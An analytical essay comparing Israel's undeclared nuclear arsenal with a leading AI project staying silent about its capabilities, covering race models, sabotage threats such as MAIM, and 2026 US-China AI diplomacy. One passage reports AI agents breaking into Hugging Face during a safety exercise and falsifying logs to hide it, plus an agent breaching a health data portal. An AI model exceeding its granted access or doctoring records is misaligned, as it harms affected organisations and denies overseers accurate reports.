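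*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar race between AI language models, with two to five players. Before interpreting the models' choices, the researchers checked whether they understood the game. Some recalled the rules well but were poor at tracking the race and calculating expected payoffs. Behaviour also differed greatly among the seven models tested. Such a simulation is weak evidence about how companies or governments would behave, and its results may mostly reflect which language model the researchers chose.

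### Preventive attacks, leaks and new entrants

Emery-Xu and colleagues recognise that a state may attack a rival to stop it from gaining a powerful technology, but they leave this out of their model to focus on accidents. In a model that included attacks, a leading state that revealed it was close to success might invite one. They cite Bas and Coe, who found that the estimated time until a state finishes a weapon predicts preventive war better than whether it has a weapons programme. Israel in the 1960s and Iran in 2025 faced the danger of preventive attack. Hiding progress could make an attacker hesitate, or lead it to attack early because it feared the weapon was nearly ready.

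Emery-Xu and colleagues also set in advance what each side in their model knows, so nobody can spy, leak or choose to disclose anything. In practice, the race may change what competitors know. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy. Spying works against secrecy, and Soviet espionage probably brought forward the first Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two.

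*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that the theft of algorithmic secrets or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) was among the most common events in role-playing games about an AI race. A rival that steals a model's weights has the model itself, whereas Mordechai Vanunu told the world about Israel's bomb without giving anyone a bomb.

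The models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu also assume that every competitor is already in the race, whereas the main decision for Israel's neighbours was whether to enter one. Even if such a model correctly predicts that public information makes racers less careful, it can't be used to predict whether an announcement would draw in new racers.

### Why an open secret is different

Competitors in these models respond to what they believe about one another's capabilities. By 1973 Egypt was already in the public-information case regarding the bomb's existence, so the models predict the same behaviour before and after an Israeli announcement. This result does not show that silence changed little, because it depends on the models leaving out everything else that an announcement could change.

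The models' most important omission is the domestic audience. A competitor's payoff depends on who wins and whether there is a disaster, not on whether newspapers, officers or voters think their leader has accepted defeat. The models therefore have no equivalent of H, the pressure to respond in the earlier calculation about a neighbour's decision.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues can represent that pressure as enmity. Suppose two teams already know each other's capabilities, µ is 2 and enmity is 0.5. The chance of disaster is 23 per cent. If one team publicly announces its lead and losing becomes more humiliating, enmity might rise to 1, which would raise the chance of disaster to 42 per cent even though neither team had learned anything new. By comparison, moving from private to public information at an enmity of 0.5 raises the risk only from 19 to 23 per cent. The increase in enmity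 is hypothetical, and the model applies it to both teams, but the example shows that an announcement could matter more for its effect on pride than for the information it contains.

The models apply more directly to what an open secret still conceals, such as the size of Israel's arsenal. The fit is still imperfect, because both sides hide their capabilities in the private-information case, whereas opacity requires only the leader to do so. The first two models suggest that hiding the size of a lead is most likely to help when the race is close and small advantages are decisive. Most of Israel's neighbours were very far behind. If the models applied to them, Israel would have had more reason to reveal the size of its lead than to hide it, because rivals who know they cannot catch up have less to gain by racing.

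## Whether silence would calm or provoke rivals of a leading AI project

The Modern War Institute notes that experts and officials often look to nuclear history for lessons about artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. The usual comparisons are with the first atomic bomb and the Cold War. Nobody appears to have published a comparison between a leading AI project and Israel's undeclared arsenal.

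The closest match, *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It describes governments that blur the line between commercial and strategic AI programmes to keep access to foreign data, technology and researchers. Its example is China, where nominally commercial firms have close ties to the armed forces and intelligence services. This ambiguity hides a programme's purpose, so it is closer to Ben-Gurion's story about desalination than to opacity. The comparison with opacity is therefore an untested analogy.

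A leading AI project, whether a company or a state programme, would be practising opacity if it refused to confirm that it had an important capability, such as AI that can do research without human help, when its rivals were already fairly sure that it did. An official announcement or a public demonstration would count as acknowledgement. Most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind as the rivals.

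### Why silence might calm rivals

If an American laboratory announced that its AI could now develop better AI by itself, Chinese generals, officials and company heads would ask how their government would respond, and a cautious answer would look like surrender. If the laboratory said nothing, Chinese leaders who learned of this ability from their spies could spend more money, open talks or wait, and few people would know they had made a choice. An American president would benefit from Chinese silence in the same way, perhaps more, because he also answers to Congress and voters.

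An announcement would also give rivals a deadline, which Israel never gave its neighbours. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump's proclamation that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Anyone who believes this and hears that another country is about to win will think they have only until then to catch up, steal the technology or attack.

The same article suggests that governments may stay calm as long as nothing forces them to confront superintelligence. Officials have no experience of it and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, so they are less likely to start a war to prevent it. They would be most willing to risk nuclear war if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. A silent project might keep this from being clear to them.

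The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 shows how strongly people can react to a public demonstration. R1 had reportedly been built for much less than leading American models cost. American technology shares fell sharply, and commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites later analysis suggesting that anyone who extrapolated earlier trends could have predicted R1's performance. If so, the publicity may have mattered more than the information. But senior officials in the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), so they probably learned something new from the release. Pressure to respond also does not always lead to a faster race, since several analysts concluded that the United States should restrict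 exports to China instead of speeding up its own work.

### Why silence might provoke them

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect governments to threaten any rival that tries to dominate through AI. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each state knows that others will sabotage any bid it makes for superintelligence, most likely by cyberattack but possibly by bombing its data centres.

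*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that once AI systems can design their successors without human help, the country that owns them might reach superintelligence within months or years. It could then develop weapons that overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Rivals could not trust a promise to use this power peacefully, so they would try to stop the country before it gained that power.

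Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to remain visible and vulnerable to each other, so they recommend inspections, continuing talks about what would trigger sabotage, and restraint in protecting data centres against attack. They warn that an opaque and heavily protected race would "invite panic and uncontrolled escalation". They see a use for ambiguity only about when a state would carry out its threats. American generals, for example, have hinted that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. This ambiguity helps a state deter a leading AI project but does not make the project look less threatening.

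Silence would make it easier for rivals to assume the worst. The AI Frontiers article describes two mistakes a government could make about a project it cannot see clearly. It might notice a rival buying large numbers of advanced chips, conclude that superintelligence was close, and attack what was really a national cloud computing service. Or it might overlook a new design and discover too late that it had lost. A government that thinks losing would be permanent will fear the second mistake more and may attack on weak evidence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) likewise warns that rivals "will act on rumors rather than facts" if they believe an adversary is months from AGI.

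A government that fears the worst about a rival's progress may also race. Several Manhattan Project scientists accepted a small risk that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. They later blamed the project's lack of caution largely on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*. The same paper finds evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress in AI. Sarah Kreps, in an essay summarised in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), attributes much of the danger to the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives.

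Silence can help a leading project avoid sabotage if it keeps rivals' estimates of the project's chances low. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the project gave its owner a decisive advantage, and sabotage would certainly work but the rival would lose 20 by carrying it out. The rival will attack if it puts the chance of a decisive advantage above 20 per cent. If silence leads it to guess 30 per cent, it attacks. A project whose real chance was 5 per cent could prevent this by showing the rival evidence of that. A project with a 90 per cent chance has no such evidence, and can only hope that silence keeps the rival's guess below 20 per cent. Projects far from success therefore have a reason to be open, and rivals have a reason to read silence as a sign that success is near.

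Critics doubt that governments would carry out such sabotage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* argues that the triggers are unclear and hard to monitor, and that sabotage might not stop a project. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* questions whether either country could gain a decisive lead when they are probably only months apart. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a country loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or suffers sabotage, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force a determined rival to spend money on protection and push it towards less alarming methods.

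If the critics are right, silence is less likely to provoke an attack. It could still make rivals race harder, because a government that cannot stop a project it fears has more reason to build its own.

### Whether a project could stay hidden

Supporters of an American race to superintelligence believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses these assumptions to argue against the race, because China would then have good reason to see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories.

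According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could avoid this danger in only three situations:

- China has not realised what superintelligence would mean, in which case there is no race to win.
- China does not know how far the American project has got.
- China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning the race itself, which leaves the Americans no lead to spend on safety.

They think secrecy is unlikely to work, because China could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' activity. They also think good security would give China a stronger reason to attack, because it could not then keep pace by stealing the research.

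They propose instead that the two countries agree not to build superintelligence. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to hold back if the other does, but would race if the other raced. In their illustration, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the other side is holding back, then holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so a country should hold back if p is greater than 1/9, or about 11 per cent. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, p would have to be greater than one half.

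Silence could make rivals less confident that the leader will stop, because a leader that had privately decided to stop but would not discuss its work would look the same as one racing in secret. Inspections could prevent this without being perfect. They would only have to convince each side that the other was likely enough to stop for it to be worth stopping too.

This result depends on how much each government values winning. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, a country would race even if it were certain the other had stopped. Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers of war and of losing control of the AI make such a high value irrational, but a confident government may disagree. Boasts about what the winner will gain could make such confidence more common. A leading project might therefore make a race less likely by saying less about those gains, as long as it let others see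 what it was doing.

### A growing capability in daily use

Israel's arsenal seems to have changed slowly, so a neighbour that knew its rough size one year had a fair idea of its size the next. A leading AI project could improve a lot in a few months, so a rival's estimate would quickly go out of date. If the project said nothing, the rival would have to guess how fast it was improving as well as how good it already was.

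Israeli officials also gave the same answer throughout, so nobody could tell from their silence when the first weapon was ready or when the arsenal grew. AI companies usually publish a lot about their work, so rivals would notice if one suddenly stopped. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing articles on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

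Israel treated its bomb as a last resort, and its neighbours could go for years without seeing any effect of it. Companies sell AI every day, and armed forces and intelligence services can use the same systems. A foreign company that loses customers to a better model can feel pressure to match it without any official announcement. A commercial project would also find it hard to stay silent, because it has to tell customers and investors what its products can do.

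Unlike a stored warhead, an AI system can also reveal its abilities without its owner's consent. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. The Australian government later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a health data portal.

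Wide commercial use makes agreements harder as well. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that countries can control a technology most easily if inspectors can tell its military uses from its civilian ones and if it is not deeply embedded in the economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition, but argue that a project to build superintelligence would stand out because it would need the largest data centres. This may be too optimistic, because a company could use the same data centre to train a commercial model and to work towards superintelligence, and satellite images could not show which it was doing.

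### What rivals can see and what staff can leak

A rival can easily see that a leading AI project exists, but has more trouble working out what its systems can do. Katzke and Futerman stress how visible large data centres are. The AI Frontiers article responds that better algorithms, model designs and training data may matter just as much, and satellite photographs show none of these. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that AI capability can't be counted like aircraft or missiles, so two governments could look at the same evidence and each believe it was ahead.

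The analogy between Israeli opacity and silence about AI has a serious problem. Israel's neighbours eventually regarded it as settled that Israel had the bomb, but a silent AI project would probably leave its rivals in real doubt about whether it had reached some dangerous capability. The better Israeli parallel may be the years from 1960 to 1967, when outsiders knew about Dimona but not whether it had produced a weapon. Egypt planned to bomb the site during that period. Silence about AI could become more like opacity later, once everyone was sure that the leader had superintelligence, but by then it might be too late for rivals to respond.

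Staff would probably leak some of a project's secrets. Even Israel, with its military censors, could not stop Vanunu from leaking. Katzke and Futerman list carelessness, political conviction, bribery and blackmail as reasons why AI researchers might pass on secrets. They also warn that very strict security could put off talented people and concentrate the work in a few places that an enemy could attack.

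Leaks could reassure rivals or alarm them. Katzke and Futerman count whistle-blowers among the ways to check that a country is keeping an agreement. An insider who confirmed that a project had stopped would make its restraint more believable. But a leak about a secret breakthrough would make that restraint harder to believe, and an official denial would do little to calm a government that already feared one.

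### Patrons, catching up and decisive leads

Israel's patron, the United States, defended it at the United Nations, protected several of its neighbours and urged them not to build a bomb. A leading American AI project has no such patron. The United States can press its allies and try to slow China with export controls, but it cannot offer China protection in return for restraint, because China's main fear is the United States. The Israeli arrangement could work better among American allies. Washington might persuade Britain, Japan or South Korea not to start their own programmes by promising them access to American AI, and it could probably do this more quietly if no American laboratory had declared victory.

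Most of Israel's neighbours were far from having a bomb. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, thinks the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The simplest formal models suggest that hiding the size of a lead is most likely to make competitors more careful when a race is close. A close rival can also respond to an announcement with a serious effort, whereas Egypt in 1970 could have done little more than begin one. China is therefore in something like Pakistan's position in May 1998, with much of the work already done.

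These differences matter less than whether the lead could become decisive. Israel's bomb protected it from destruction but did not let it disarm or rule its neighbours, so they did not need to act quickly. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could make it possible to disarm a nuclear power without suffering devastating retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that the political scientist James Fearon doubts this and expects countermeasures to keep nuclear weapons safe. Other analysts think that espionage would soon erase any advantage. But a government that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might become quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded.

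If an AI project could gain a decisive lead, rivals would have to act before they were sure it was close to one, and an undeclared project would frighten them more than a visible one that was clearly not close. If no lead could be decisive, rivals could tolerate an undeclared one, as Israel's rivals tolerated its arsenal.

Some analysts want to make a lead in AI less dangerous to those who are behind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making a country's AI industry more resilient, so that neither side expects lasting dominance to follow from reaching AGI first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A government that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to panic when the rival kept its progress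 secret.

### What American companies disclosed in 2026

The leading American companies have not practised opacity. In September 2026 Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that its Claude models had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and people still supervised the work. But it concerns the development that Hendrycks and Khoja consider the best reason for sabotage.

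In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many came with proofs that a computer can check, though OpenAI said the others could contain errors. OpenAI had also given only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

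These companies announce what their systems can do while keeping some of the systems to themselves. Israel did roughly the reverse, letting its neighbours become sure it had the weapon without announcing it. In the earlier calculation, a company that boasts about a model nobody else can examine risks raising both H, the humiliation of not responding, and F, the fear of something worse. The proofs reduce F a little, because foreign mathematicians can check them and judge the model's ability in one field. They are much weaker evidence of its ability in AI research or weapons design.

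Companies may have good reasons to restrict a model, since a public release could give criminals a dangerous tool. But a foreign government could see the restriction as caution or as an attempt to keep a military advantage. It would help if independent evaluators whom the rival also trusted could examine the model and report what it could not do. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* proposes a version of this called structured transparency, in which each side can verify what the other's weapons can and cannot do but may keep sensitive details secret.

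### How China has responded

There is little public evidence of how Chinese officials and laboratories interpret American announcements, and even less of how they interpret American silence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. American companies have publicly pursued that goal for years, so China's apparent restraint is some evidence against the idea that a public challenge forces a rival to match it. However, announcing a goal is much less provocative than announcing success, and a secret Chinese effort would look the same from outside as restraint.

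According to AI Frontiers, the leading American laboratories all say they want to build AGI or superintelligence, while China's top laboratories refer to the national goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The Chinese laboratories may have more modest aims, or may prefer not to alarm anyone. Leading Chinese companies also publish more and more of their models openly, which lets American researchers examine them. This can reassure a rival about the published models, but the company may have kept back better ones.

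Chinese officials have been careful with American vocabulary. Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in 2026 and claimed after a summit in Washington that September that President Xi Jinping liked the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, but said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the talks agreed on at the summit a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calling them an "AI Dialogue". Beijing may have wanted to avoid endorsing the idea of a race to superintelligence, or it may only have disliked the phrase.

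The governments agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, to hold another exchange by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two sides also expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings and that either side could use the channel to warn the other promptly of a serious incident.

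The channel could limit one danger of silence, that a government mistakes an accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents and then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

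An American official could also use the dialogue to tell Chinese counterparts privately what a new model could do and how its developer was controlling it. That would avoid a public challenge to China, and neither government would have to answer to a domestic audience. Nixon and Meir also reached their understanding in private, though they were friends and both wanted to keep quiet. Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead with China, and VOA's experts do not expect the talks to cover technological cooperation. Chinese officials will still have to learn the size of that lead mainly from their spies and from what American companies choose to publish.
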